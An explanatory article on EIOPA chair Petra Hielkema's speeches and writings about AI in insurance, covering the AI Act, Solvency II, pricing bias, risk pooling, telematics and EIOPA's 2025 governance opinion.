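# Petra Hielkema on artificial intelligence in insurance and its supervision

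## Who is Petra Hielkema, and what say does she have over insurers' use of AI?

Petra Hielkema has chaired the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) since September 2021. EIOPA is the EU authority in Frankfurt that coordinates the national supervisors of insurers and workplace pension funds. Insurers use artificial intelligence to estimate risks, set premiums, look for fraud, settle claims and answer customers' questions. Since 2022 Hielkema has spoken repeatedly about what this means for policyholders and how the authorities should supervise it. Her position gives her a large audience but rather little direct power over any single insurer.

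She came to EIOPA from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, which also supervises insurers. According to *Petra Hielkema*, a biography on the website of the conference organiser Ethos Events, she joined the bank in February 2007 as a policy adviser and helped develop Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' capital, governance and risk management. She became head of insurance policy in 2013, took over the bank's centre for "fit and proper" assessments in 2015, moved to payments and markets in 2017 and finished as division director for insurance supervision. In that last post she also chaired EIOPA's policy committee. She mentions Solvency II in nearly everything she has said about AI, usually to argue that insurers' models have always been subject to the law.

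The European Parliament's economic committee backed Petra Hielkema's appointment as head of EIOPA in May 2021 by 54 votes to none, with four abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Petra Hielkema's appointment as head of EIOPA*). Her first five-year term began on 1 September 2021. In March 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, extended it by five years from 1 September 2026 (*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/834*, 2026). The rules allow only one extension, so her time at EIOPA is due to end in August 2031. EIOPA's Board of Supervisors, which includes the heads of the national authorities whose work she coordinates, assessed her performance as "satisfactory" and proposed the extension.

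Since December 2024, Hielkema has also been vice-chair of the executive committee of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), where supervisors from around the world agree on common standards. Ethos Events lists her as "Champion" of the IAIS's Fintech Forum, which deals with financial technology.

### Six speeches and two articles

Most of what Hielkema has said about AI is in six speeches on EIOPA's website and two articles under her name. Several of them concern the AI Act, the EU's law on AI in all sectors.

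- *Opening remarks* (15 December 2022), at EIOPA's own event on AI governance, while the AI Act was still a proposal. She opposed putting insurance uses on its high-risk list.
- *Acting on AI*, an article in the 2022–2023 annual report of Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, with the same objection.
- *Supervising Digital Transformation in the Age of AI* (20 March 2025), at an insurance technology conference in London. It has her fullest account of the laws.
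- *Supervision of AI* (16 September 2025), from Frankfurt to an audience in Singapore.
- *Insurance, innovation and investment* (March 2026), an article in the magazine of Eurofi, a think tank on European financial regulation.
- *Supervising innovation in insurance* (15 April 2026), in Vienna, on generative AI and new kinds of customer data.
- *Keynote speech for AAE's European conference of actuaries* (18 June 2026), to the Actuarial Association of Europe, partly on which models need strict control.
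- *Keynote speech at the Geneva Association PROGRES-Seminar* (2 September 2026), in Brussels on the second day of her second term, with a warning that insurers relying on one model may all go wrong together.

EIOPA publishes all the speeches with the note "check against delivery", so the published texts are scripts, and Hielkema may have departed from them when she spoke.

It is harder to tell how much of what she says is her own thinking. She mostly speaks as "we" or as EIOPA, and *Acting on AI* presents its opinions as "EIOPA's view" even though it carries her name. But in London in March 2025, she used the words "in my view" when she said that progress is at its best when innovation and regulation are in balance. By September, Hielkema was calling much the same idea "our conviction".

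Long stretches of those two speeches are identical, including the lines about wearable devices and GPS-tracked cars, the explanation of the AI Act, and the hope that AI will not drive "a wedge between people". The scripts' exact wording is not always reliable. On both occasions Hielkema said that EIOPA had "recently published an Opinion" on AI governance. This was right in September, because the opinion had come out in August, but in March there was only a draft. Arthur Cox's *EIOPA Consults on Draft Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), a law firm's note published four days after the London speech, described a text still out for consultation.

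The changes between the two versions are probably more informative. The September script adds a remark that the AI Act's strictest duties should not be "new" to insurers, since Solvency II and the law on insurance sales already had "the same expectations". It also adds passages on biased data and on the sharing of risk among policyholders.

Other people at EIOPA clearly help draft Hielkema's texts. The Eurofi article of March 2026 ends with thanks to Malte Heissel for his contribution. An earlier piece in the same magazine, *Scaling AI in insurance* (2025), is by Fausto Parente, EIOPA's executive director, but its paragraphs on generative AI match her speech of 16 September 2025 almost word for word. The texts are best read as EIOPA's position, as its chair presented it to a particular audience. Any change in that position between 2022 and 2026 is a change in what EIOPA was ready to say in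 public, and her private opinion may or may not have changed with it.

Hielkema is blunter when she speaks without a script. *Insurers Acting Like Banks Must Grasp Loan Risk, EIOPA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on an interview in London in June 2026 about insurers moving into private lending. She warned about firms that join in when "things get fancy". "But then, do you know what you get into?" she asked. She was not talking about AI, but the same question would apply to an insurer buying a language model.

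AI has not been prominent in Hielkema's appearances before the European Parliament either. Her *Statement to the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee of the European Parliament* (2025), given on 17 November, covers capital rules, pensions and natural catastrophes but does not discuss AI. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's dispatch *Eiopa* quotes her on pensions from the hearing of 28 September 2026.

### What EIOPA can and cannot do

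The national authority in an insurer's own member state supervises the insurer day to day, and can examine and demand changes to its governance. Hielkema told Parliament that insurance supervision "remains largely national". EIOPA works mostly indirectly, by trying to get the national authorities to interpret the same law in the same way.

EIOPA does this partly through opinions. Its August 2025 opinion on AI systems in insurance covers data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cyber security, explainability (how far people can be told why a model gave a particular result) and human oversight. Hielkema said in September 2025 that the opinion "does not add regulation". National supervisors learn from it how to apply existing insurance law to AI, and insurers learn what their supervisors will expect. EIOPA also writes guidelines and sometimes withdraws them, as it did with most of its guidelines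 on IT risk when a new EU law covered the same subject.

EIOPA also collects much of the evidence on AI in insurance. It reviewed the use of data analytics in motor and health insurance in 2018–2019. Its 2024 market survey found that about half of non-life insurers and a quarter of life insurers used AI, and a later survey on generative AI covered nearly 350 insurers in 25 countries. Hielkema draws on these surveys in most of her speeches. Their coverage is wide, but their weakness is that insurers are describing their own conduct to an authority that coordinates their supervisors.

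In a December 2022 speech, Hielkema called EIOPA a "technical advisory body" for lawmakers. She said in the same speech that EIOPA did not support listing insurance uses of AI as high-risk, but the final AI Act lists two. Her work at the IAIS has a similar limit, since the association's July 2025 paper on supervising AI guides supervisors but does not bind insurers.

Hielkema would like EIOPA to have more power than this. In November 2025 she asked Parliament to give EIOPA's Board of Supervisors "targeted intervention powers" for cases in which a national supervisor is "unable or unwilling to act". She did not connect the request to AI. The Eurofi article of March 2026 comes closer to doing so, arguing that digitalisation crosses borders and that "more centralised coordination" would help. For now the existing division of labour remains, which can disappoint people who expect a European authority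 to step in. According to the headline of bankingnews.gr's *Αποκάλυψη ΒΝ* (2026), published on 1 October 2026, EIOPA told Greek policyholders that it does not intervene in health premiums.

The exception that matters for AI is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which European authorities oversee technology suppliers on which the financial sector critically depends. Hielkema said in March 2025 that this oversight would begin later that year, and she is a member of the forum that deals with it. A cloud company that runs models for insurers in a dozen countries could come under European oversight, while national supervisors would still oversee the insurers.

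### The laws she keeps citing

Solvency II is the oldest law she relies on. Its Article 41 requires insurers to have "an effective system of governance" that provides for sound and prudent management of the business. This wording is general enough to cover a pricing model as well as an investment portfolio. More detailed rules under the same law deal with data quality, model validation and record-keeping.

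The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) governs how firms design and sell insurance. Anyone selling a policy must act in the customer's best interests, and insurers must have a process for designing and reviewing their products. In 2022 Hielkema said that these product rules "encompass fair and ethical use of data". That is EIOPA's reading of a broad duty, and the phrase contains no fairness test that an insurer could run on a model.

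DORA covers technology failures and cyberattacks. It requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, test their resilience, report serious incidents and share information about threats. Hielkema cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage in London as an example of what the law is for. She also told insurers that DORA should look familiar because Solvency II had already led to similar rules for them, but that it was new for technology suppliers.

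Unlike the other three, the AI Act applies across all sectors, including to car makers, the police and EIOPA itself. It defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Act and Insurance Sector Overview*. The definition matters a great deal to insurers because they have calculated premiums with statistical models for decades and do not want all of those models to count as AI.

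The Act sets duties according to four levels of risk. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, and Hielkema gave social scoring and manipulative systems as examples. In insurance, the next level, high risk, covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health cover. Arthur Cox notes that no other insurance-specific use is on the high-risk list. An insurer with such a system will have to meet standards for data quality and governance, keep records, retain human oversight, tell people beforehand that it is using the system on them, and be able to explain the result meaningfully.

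Limited-risk systems carry lighter duties, mainly to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. Minimal-risk systems carry hardly any. Firms must still ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, which the Act calls AI literacy. Insurance laws continue to apply at every risk level.

### One insurer, three models

An imaginary insurer sells life and motor cover and runs three AI systems. The first prices life policies. An applicant enters her age, her health history and whether she smokes, and a machine-learning model estimates her risk and returns a premium. This is a high-risk system. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the insurer will have to tell her in advance that it uses one, ensure that a person can oversee it, and explain to her why she was given that premium. Solvency II requires the insurer to govern the model soundly, the IDD requires it to put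 her interests first when it sells her the policy, and DORA applies to the computers the model runs on.

Whether the AI Act protects the applicant may depend on how the insurer built the model. The insurer could have used a generalised linear model, a statistical method in which an actuary can see directly how much smoking adds to the premium. Hielkema said in both of her 2025 speeches that recent clarifications from the European Commission suggested such traditional methods "may be excluded" from the Act. If so, the applicant could give the same answers and get the same premium, but would be protected only by the insurance laws.

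The motor-claims model looks at photographs of a damaged car and proposes a payout. It is not on the high-risk list, so the AI Act adds little beyond staff training. The main constraints come from Solvency II and DORA, and the IDD applies to the policy the driver bought. EIOPA wrote its 2025 opinion largely for systems like this one. Although the model is outside the high-risk category, an error can leave a driver thousands of euros short. The IAIS paper, as Hielkema described it, treats a system that determines payouts as riskier than one that retrieves documents, so a supervisor who follows its advice will spend time on the claims model. The same applies to motor pricing, including premiums based on how and when somebody drives.

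The insurer's specific duty under the AI Act is to tell customers that the chatbot is a machine. That doesn't help a customer who asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe and is confidently but wrongly told that it does. The relevant law for her is the IDD if the answer helped to sell her the policy, and otherwise the general duty of sound governance under Solvency II. If the insurer rents the chatbot from a technology company, as many do, it must also manage that dependence under DORA.

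## What does she say AI can do for insurance customers, and to them?

In December 2022 Hielkema said that AI algorithms can turn texts and images into data, "dramatically speeding up claims processing times". She also credited AI with more accurate risk assessment and a more efficient fight against fraud. In *Innovation, inclusion and insurance*, an article for Insurance Europe, Hielkema (2025) added cheaper claims processing and "parametric" cover, which pays out automatically when a measurement such as rainfall passes an agreed level. By April 2026 she was also talking about products that adapt to each customer's needs.

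Faster claims handling is the best supported of these benefits, though the evidence is mixed. For EIOPA's *Consumer Trends Report 2024* (2025), 27 national supervisors answered questions about AI, and 13 named easier and faster claims handling as a benefit. Five mentioned wider coverage through more precise risk assessment, and four mentioned products that fit customers' preferences better. One provider reportedly settled a claim for stolen property in three seconds without human involvement.

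Customers seem less impressed with digital claims handling than they were. In EIOPA's 2024 consumer survey, 52% said that online automation made claims faster and easier, whereas 62% had said in 2023 that digitalisation made them easier. EIOPA's ratio of open claims in motor liability insurance also rose, from 34% in 2022 to 36% in 2023, which may mean that claims were taking longer to settle. Besides slowness, customers complain that insurers reject claims without good reason or pay too little, and a quicker decision doesn't help with either. In September 2025 Hielkema acknowledged part of this, listing "excessive standardisation of settlement procedures" among AI's drawbacks.

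She says less about fraud. She gave no figures in 2022, and in April 2026 she credited better fraud detection to blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, rather than to AI.

### Bias, black boxes and personal data

Hielkema traces bias to the records developers use to train AI systems. In September 2025 she said that if those records reflect "decades of gender inequality", the system can "perpetuate and scale these biases". She gave no insurance example, but a fraud model could show the same problem. Suppose an insurer's investigators spent years checking claims from one poor district more closely than others. They would have found more fraud there, partly because they looked harder. A model trained on their files would flag the district's claims more often, investigators would follow the flags, and the next set of training data would seem to confirm the pattern. The model would also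 spread the bias further than one prejudiced investigator could, because it would apply the same pattern to every claim.

Her remedy is "debiasing both data and algorithms". This is awkward in insurance, because insurers are supposed to treat people differently according to their risk. In the same speech she said that technology should treat people fairly regardless of age, among other things. But Hielkema (2024), in *Data as a driver of inclusion in insurance*, had pointed out that insurers may use age when they decide on some kinds of cover. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, but insurance law permits the use of disability and age for certain products. An insurer that "debiases" a model therefore has to decide which differences in the data are unfair and which are legitimate differences in risk, and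 Hielkema doesn't say how it should do so.

Testing for bias can also require more personal data. An insurer that doesn't know its customers' ethnic origin will struggle to find out whether its model overcharges one group. Hielkema noted in 2024 that the AI Act lets firms collect personal data to track discrimination. This is sensible, but it can add to the sensitive information an insurer holds.

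Many insurers may not be checking whether their algorithms treat customers fairly. In a survey by the Italian supervisor on machine learning in retail insurance, cited by EIOPA, about 27% of companies used at least one such algorithm in processes that directly affect customers. These companies held 78% of the non-life market. By their own account, 56% of them had internal ways to assess fairness to policyholders and detect unwanted exclusion or discrimination.

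Opaque decisions make all this harder for customers to discover. In 2022 Hielkema named bias and the "black-box" effect among the main risks for consumers. If a customer's premium doubles and nobody at the insurer can tell her whether the cause is her age, her claims history or a mistake in her address, she has nothing specific to dispute. National supervisors told EIOPA that AI mistakes can go "unnoticed or unchallenged", and that a lack of explanation can make unfair exclusion worse. In her 2024 article Hielkema also warned of pricing methods that are "very complex for consumers to assess" and of exclusions hidden in the cover.

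On personal data, she relies mainly on one statistic. In a September 2025 speech, she said that 24% of EU consumers do not trust insurers to collect and use their data ethically. The figure is correct and comes from EIOPA's *Eurobarometer 2024* (2025), a survey based on 25,951 online interviews with adults across the EU. EIOPA also printed it, in almost the same words, in the *Consumer Trends Report*. Distrust was higher among younger people. The survey also found that 17% thought insurers had asked for unnecessary data when selling them a policy online, a result Hielkema did not mention in that speech.

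The 24% figure is limited evidence of how people feel about AI, because the question concerned personal data in general, not a model that sets their premium. The other 76% don't necessarily trust insurers with their data. Hielkema worries that unrestricted innovation could erode trust, but general trust in insurers did not fall between EIOPA's 2024 survey, where it was 50%, and its *Eurobarometer 2025* (2025), where it was 53%. Some of the distrust may depend on the terms for sharing data. In a 2025 Insurance Europe survey, young people were cautious about sharing personal data, but 54% were willing to do so if they could opt out.

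### One hundred drivers

The risk Hielkema explains most fully is that cover becomes more expensive or unavailable for the people who most need it. National supervisors had told EIOPA that AI could raise premiums or reduce access for "high-risk or vulnerable clients", and Hielkema repeated this concern in September 2025. She then connected it to mutualisation, the sharing of losses across a pool of policyholders, in a passage taken almost unchanged from her July 2025 article.

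She argues that a broad and varied pool keeps cover affordable for people with higher risks. More data and better models let insurers estimate each person's risk more precisely and charge a more individual price. People with low risks get lower premiums, but the pool breaks into smaller ones, and people with high risks share risk only with each other. Some then cannot afford their premiums, or insurers refuse to cover them.

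This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer covers 100 drivers. Ninety have expected claims of €300 a year each and ten have expected claims of €1,300 each, so the insurer expects to pay €40,000 a year (€27,000 + €13,000). If it can't tell the drivers apart, it charges everyone €400. Each of the ninety then pays €100 more than their expected claims, and this extra €9,000 lets each of the other ten pay €900 less than theirs.

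Now the insurer buys a model that can tell the two groups apart, and charges the ninety €300 each and the ten €1,300 each. The ninety save a quarter of their premium, and the ten pay more than three times what they paid before. The model doesn't prevent any accidents, so total claims are still €40,000 and the €9,000 that the ninety save is paid by the ten.

Even then, drivers still share some of the risk. The €300 is an average, and it could mean that three of the ninety drivers have accidents costing €9,000 each while the other 87 have none. The 87 still pay for most of the damage. Accurate pricing ends the subsidy that people with low expected claims pay to people with high ones, but this kind of pooling remains as long as nobody can predict who will crash. Hielkema tends to treat the two as the same thing. In 2024 she accepted that private insurers normally link premiums to individual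 risk, but she also described mutualisation as people who make no claims helping to pay for "customers with higher underwriting risk". Her warning only really makes sense as a warning about the subsidy.

A well-meaning insurer would probably also struggle to act on it. Suppose the insurer keeps charging everyone €400, and a rival with better data offers the ninety drivers €300. If 45 of them leave, the insurer still has 55 drivers, with expected claims of €26,500, and must charge each about €482 to break even. The higher price gives the remaining low-risk drivers more reason to leave. Once all ninety have left, the other ten would pay a total of €4,000 at the original price, but their expected claims are €13,000. The insurer must either raise its price to €1,300 or lose €9,000 a year.

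Real customers don't all compare prices every year, so a real pool would probably break up more slowly. But a single insurer can't preserve it for long if competitors can identify the customers who are cheaper to insure. Either a rule has to stop all insurers from using certain information, or somebody outside the market has to pay the subsidy.

EU law has no general rule on how widely insurers must share risks among customers. Hielkema said in 2024 that EU insurance regulation contains "no definition of a necessary level of mutualisation". Solvency II requires insurers to set aside enough money for the risks they take on, but does not specify how widely they must share those risks. The rules on product design require fair pricing for a defined target market without setting a minimum size for it, so an insurer could define it as careful drivers with short commutes. The Charter's ban on discrimination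 sets an outer limit. In her articles of 2024 and 2025, Hielkema called for digital ethics and for mutualisation to remain "a core principle", but she did not propose a minimum level of it.

People discussing natural catastrophes have been more direct about who would have to act. According to Eurofi's *Leveraging the role of insurance in the EU economy* (2026), a seminar summary, protecting mutualisation requires both public action and a commitment from insurers to keep covering all territories. Competition creates a similar problem in flood and motor cover, although the markets differ and the seminar was not about AI. An insurer that keeps covering a flood plain at an average price can lose its customers on the hills to cheaper rivals.

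### The careful young driver and the night-shift worker

Hielkema's best example is telematics, the use of a device or phone to record how, when and where somebody drives. In Vienna in April 2026, she said that premiums based on such data were "no longer a niche product". She said a system that might reward a careful young driver could also "price out" a shift worker who often has to travel at night, or a driver whose journeys reveal a home in a poor neighbourhood.

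Without telematics, an insurer would judge the young driver largely by her age, but with it she can prove the insurer wrong by braking gently and keeping to the speed limit. The shift worker can drive just as gently and still pay more because he is on the road at 3 a.m. If night driving leads to more accidents, his higher premium is accurate, and fixing errors in the model would not help him. Hielkema described this danger as a system that is "highly accurate from an actuarial perspective" but socially troubling.

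In a deprived postcode, journey data may also act as a proxy for income, so an insurer could charge poorer people more without asking what they earn. If poorer areas have more accidents, the same data reflects both a real risk and a social disadvantage, and the insurer can't easily separate them.

Hielkema's clearest example of exclusion concerns motor insurance, which the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out. Yet liability insurance is compulsory for drivers across the EU, so someone who can't afford it can't lawfully drive. A shift worker in a town with no night buses might lose his job as a result.

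### When better data help

Two years earlier, in *Data as a driver of inclusion in insurance*, she had used telematics as an example of the opposite effect. EIOPA published the piece in May 2024 as an opinion by its chair, and Insurance Europe printed it under Hielkema's name, though it ends by thanking Timothy Shakesby for his contribution. She wrote that there should be "no automatic presumption" that greater accuracy means greater exclusion. She argued that data can help customers reduce their risks, which lowers prices, and can make previously uninsurable people insurable. She mentioned telematics for some drivers, smart watches for health insurance and flood sensors for homes. Insurance Europe similarly argues that personalised prevention allows "greater financial inclusion".

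Suppose the ten expensive drivers among the hundred are all under 21, and the insurer charges each of them €1,300 because of their age. With telematics, the insurer finds that four are careful, with expected claims of €400 each, and six are reckless, with expected claims of €1,900 each. If it sets premiums to match, the four may now be able to afford a car, but the six will pay €600 more and may have to give theirs up. Telematics could therefore improve inclusion for the careful drivers while reducing it for the reckless ones.

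Prevention is a stronger argument because it can reduce total claims. If the device's warnings lead the six to slow down, and their expected claims fall back to €1,300, the insurer's total expected claims for all 100 drivers fall from €40,000 to €36,400. The six then pay no more than they did before telematics, the four pay far less, and there are fewer accidents. But this works only for risks that people can change, so it doesn't help the night-shift worker or someone with an inherited illness.

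In 2025 Hielkema added examples of people who are hard to insure because insurers know too little about them. Climate data could improve smallholder farmers' access to agricultural insurance, and employment and income data could support flexible income protection for gig workers. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may refuse it or add a large safety margin to the premium, so better information could help these people get cover without excluding anyone else. These are her most persuasive examples of inclusion, although she presented them as possibilities and gave no results from actual schemes.

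In the 2024 article, Hielkema also wrote that people with higher risks might pay more or be refused by insurers, and she singled out price differences that have nothing to do with risk. An insurer can use data to estimate how likely a customer is to leave if the premium rises, and then charge more to those who will probably stay. Two drivers with the same expected claims of €300 might pay €320 and €420, a difference that can't be justified as more accurate pricing of risk.

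### Has personalised pricing excluded anyone?

The European evidence is stronger on unfair prices than on exclusion. EIOPA's *Third IDD application report* (2026) examines how the law on insurance sales has worked in practice. According to a newsletter summary, *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026), the Dutch conduct supervisor found that almost half of non-life insurers made higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones. The German supervisor found similar patterns, with differences in premiums that went beyond actuarial calculations. These findings support Hielkema's concern about pricing that isn't based on risk, but they don't show how much of it involved AI or that any customers were excluded from insurance.

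Hielkema's main source on exclusion in September 2025 was the *Consumer Trends Report*, whose chapter on AI does not count the people whom insurers refused or priced out. National supervisors reported that AI could lead to exclusion, but also that it could lower costs and increase insurability for some consumers. The report shows that fewer people had certain kinds of cover in 2024 than in 2023, with falls of three percentage points each for household insurance and non-compulsory motor insurance. EIOPA suggested that this might be because people had lower disposable incomes or did not see the products as essential. Unaffordable premiums may be part of the cause, but nothing in these figures connects them to personalised pricing.

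Hielkema has known about this gap for some time. In December 2022 she said that EIOPA would try to better understand what data-driven business models meant for financial inclusion. In May 2024 she wrote that "we need to do much more to measure, identify and act on" inclusion and exclusion. She uses pooling to explain how exclusion could happen, and her arithmetic is sound, but she has not shown how many Europeans it has already affected.

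EIOPA asked a Consultative Expert Group on Data Use in Insurance to examine part of the problem. XBRL International's *EIOPA launches expert group on data use in insurance* (2025) said the group would weigh better risk assessment and pricing against excessive personalisation that could undermine risk pooling. EIOPA (2025) named 26 members, including about ten from insurers such as Allianz, AXA and Zurich, one from Insurance Europe, one each from the European consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Finance Watch, and several academics and consultants. Insurers understand their own use of data best, but they also have the most to lose from a rule that limits it.

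The group started in March 2025 and was due to finish within 12 months. In April 2026 Hielkema said that its report would come out in June. It is unclear whether EIOPA published it then, or what the group concluded. On 10 July 2026 EIOPA published a paper on the same subject, *Impact of digitalisation on risk mutualisation, ethical considerations*, but it came from a separate body, EIOPA's standing Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group.

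## How does she want insurers' AI to be supervised?

Hielkema wants insurance supervisors to deal with these risks, mostly under insurance law. She has held that view since December 2022, but her attitude to the AI Act has shifted. She first opposed its high-risk duties for insurers, later described them as familiar, and by June 2026 was asking the EU to treat traditional pricing models differently from opaque AI.

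In 2022 Hielkema supported the Act's risk-based approach but objected to listing insurance uses as high-risk "at this moment in time". She argued that insurance supervisors "are already supervising AI risk" and, together with EIOPA, should remain responsible for it. She also wanted a narrower definition of AI that focused on techniques such as machine learning. It would exclude the mathematical models insurers had long used, including the internal models some use to calculate how much capital they must hold.

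Hielkema explained her reasons more fully in an article for Insurance Europe's annual report, where she wrote that Solvency II's detailed rules on data and models "clearly overlap" with the high-risk duties. She added that capital models raise no risk of discrimination because they use non-personal data and already need a supervisor's approval. Her point about discrimination is well founded, since capital models aren't used to make decisions about individual applicants.

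The overlap is less complete for pricing. Solvency II requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. An insurer could meet that standard with data that predict total claims well and still treat one group of customers badly.

Lawmakers listed life and health pricing as high-risk anyway. In London in March 2025 Hielkema described the listing without objecting to it, and by September she was telling insurers that the duties should not be "new" to them. In 2022 she had used the overlap with insurance law to argue for sparing insurers these duties, but now she used it to reassure them. If the listing does add a lot of work for insurers, the older laws required less than she had suggested. At least one duty, the conformity assessment, has no direct equivalent in insurance law. High-risk systems need this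 formal check against the Act's requirements, as Hadjistyllis (2026) notes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe.

### A premium of €660

On 18 June 2026 Hielkema told a congress of actuaries that the models they had used for decades "do not raise the same governance concerns as opaque, complex, self-learning systems". She named generalised linear models (GLMs) and generalised additive models (GAMs).

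A simple GLM for health cover might start from a base premium of €400 a year. It multiplies this by 1.5 for the applicant's age and by 1.1 for her region:

€400 × 1.5 × 1.1 = €660

She can check this with a calculator. With a region factor of 1 she would pay €600, so her region adds €60. Actuaries estimate the factors from past claims. Her age factor of 1.5 means that people her age have cost 50% more than people of the reference age, other things being equal. The factors stay the same until actuaries re-estimate them. A GAM can replace the fixed age bands with a smooth curve, but an actuary can still read the effect of age separately from the effect of region.

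A complex machine-learning model could also produce a price of €660, but it might combine age and region with hundreds of other details, so that the same age adds 20% for one applicant and 70% for another. The insurer would then have no single age factor to show her. If the model keeps learning from new claims, her price might also change next month without anyone deciding to change it. Hielkema argues that treating the two kinds of model alike would risk "creating burden without improving protection".

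The European Commission has partly accepted this. In a footnote, EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) quotes the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI. These exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that they don't go beyond "basic data processing". Long use of a system can be a sign that it qualifies for this exclusion. Linear and logistic regression are both types of GLM, so insurers have some reason to hope that their GLMs will be excluded. But the quoted paragraph is about mathematical optimisation and doesn't mention GLMs by name or insurance pricing.

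A second set of guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), was a chance to settle the question. The draft covers what counts as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and how the Act relates to Solvency II's internal models. In *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*, Lehtmets (2026) reports that the consultation ran from 19 May to 23 June. Hielkema spoke five days before it closed.

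It did not reassure the actuaries. According to Hadjistyllis, undefined terms in the Act's high-risk list could still bring in standard actuarial techniques. Their association asked the Commission to confirm that the definition of AI excludes GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate the time until an event such as death. Insurance Europe has also asked for explicit confirmation about GLMs. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

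### Should the duties depend on the model or on its use?

Hielkema told the actuaries that traditional models still deserve scrutiny, because pricing models "can still create unfair outcomes" and "data choices can still affect access". In the example of the €660 premium, suppose many of the people in the applicant's region belong to one ethnic minority. The factor of 1.1 adds €60 whether the region has worse air or the factor is standing in for ethnic origin, and nobody can tell which from the factor alone. To find out, the insurer would have to examine the data behind it, much as it would with an opaque model. EIOPA uses location and ethnicity to illustrate this kind of proxy discrimination.

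Transparency does help the applicant, because she knows what to dispute. A supervisor can also remove the region factor from a GLM and recalculate everybody's premium. Removing region from a complex model may change very little, since other details may predict it. This is a good reason for extra controls on opaque models, but a weaker one for excusing insurers that use a GLM from telling applicants about it or having a person oversee it.

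Consumer advocates put more weight on what an insurer does with a system. BETTER FINANCE, a European federation of investors and users of financial services, responded to EIOPA's consultation on its draft opinion. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI*, Commain argued that the data requirements should apply "most forcefully" where a system may significantly affect customers, most notably in underwriting, pricing and claims handling, and that insurers could have more leeway in internal processes. Commain was discussing AI systems and did not mention GLMs, but a customer's loss doesn't depend on the statistical method behind it.

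The actuaries' proposal also differs from Hielkema's. Hadjistyllis says the classification should depend on a system's autonomy and on human oversight, not on "statistical complexity or line of business". This is hard to reconcile with the request to exempt GLMs, because an insurer can use a GLM to set prices and reject applicants online without human oversight.

Rules based on use also have odd results. Compulsory motor insurance is outside the high-risk list, while optional life cover is on it. In banking, a system that only sets the price of credit is not high-risk under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm William Fry. Still, a model's use seems a better guide than its opacity to how strictly it should be supervised, though opacity seems the better guide to which controls it needs. EIOPA's opinion comes close to this view, noting that insurance law requires proportionate controls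 on mathematical models "regardless of whether they are considered AI systems or not". Hielkema wants GLMs out of the AI Act's strictest regime, but insurance supervisors would still have to check them.

### Finding a document and deciding a payout

In general, Hielkema wants supervision to be proportionate, meaning that controls should match the risk. In September 2025 she explained this with the IAIS's comparison between document retrieval and claim payouts.

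If an AI retrieval system brings up the wrong policy for a customer, the clerk using it will usually notice and search again. If a payout system values €5,000 of damage to a car at €2,000, the driver is €3,000 short and may never learn why. A supervisor should therefore spend more time on the payout system. Hielkema calls this risk-based supervision. Proportionality concerns what the supervisor demands of the insurer. For the payout system, the supervisor might ask for test results, good records and a member of staff who can overturn a decision. For the retrieval system, it might ask for little more than an entry in the insurer's list of AI systems.

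The IAIS did not think AI required any change to its global principles for insurance supervision. Hielkema said supervisors needed guidance on how to apply them "in real life", and she describes EIOPA's work in Europe the same way.

A system's risk depends on what people do with its output. If the retrieval system finds last year's policy and the clerk rejects a claim because of it, the customer may lose as much as the driver did. Commain warned that "seemingly trivial" internal uses could disrupt services to customers, and wanted insurers to carry out and document a proper assessment before calling a system low-risk. EIOPA expects an assessment of every system its opinion covers, but accepts a "relatively simple and streamlined" one where the insurer anticipates minimal impact. If the insurer misjudges that impact, it will also choose the wrong controls.

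### What EIOPA expects of insurers

Hielkema signed the August 2025 opinion on behalf of EIOPA's Board of Supervisors. It applies to AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, including most that insurers use outside life and health pricing.

An insurer should begin by assessing what each system could do to customers and to its own business. Among other things, it should consider how many customers the system affects, whether any of them are vulnerable, how sensitive the data are and how far the system acts on its own. It should also ask whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, so a motor-pricing model should score highly even though it isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The insurer then chooses controls to match, in six areas:

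- On fairness, it should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from the data, monitor the system's results and give customers a way to complain.
- On data, it should train and test the system on complete, accurate and appropriate records, including any it buys from others.
- On record-keeping, it should document the data and methods well enough for somebody to trace and reproduce the results.
- On explainability, it should be able to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of how the system works. A customer who asks should get a plain explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.
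- On human oversight, the board is responsible for the overall use of AI, and compliance, audit and actuarial staff have their own tasks.
- On accuracy and security, it should measure performance over time, have fall-back plans and protect the system from attacks such as data poisoning, in which an outsider corrupts the training data.

Insurers can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. If nobody can fully explain how a claims model gets from a photograph of a damaged car to a payout, and there is no suitable alternative, the insurer can compensate with closer human oversight, perhaps by having staff check a sample of payouts. Insurers also remain responsible for systems they buy. If a supplier won't reveal how a system works, the insurer should protect itself with contract clauses, external audits or its own tests.

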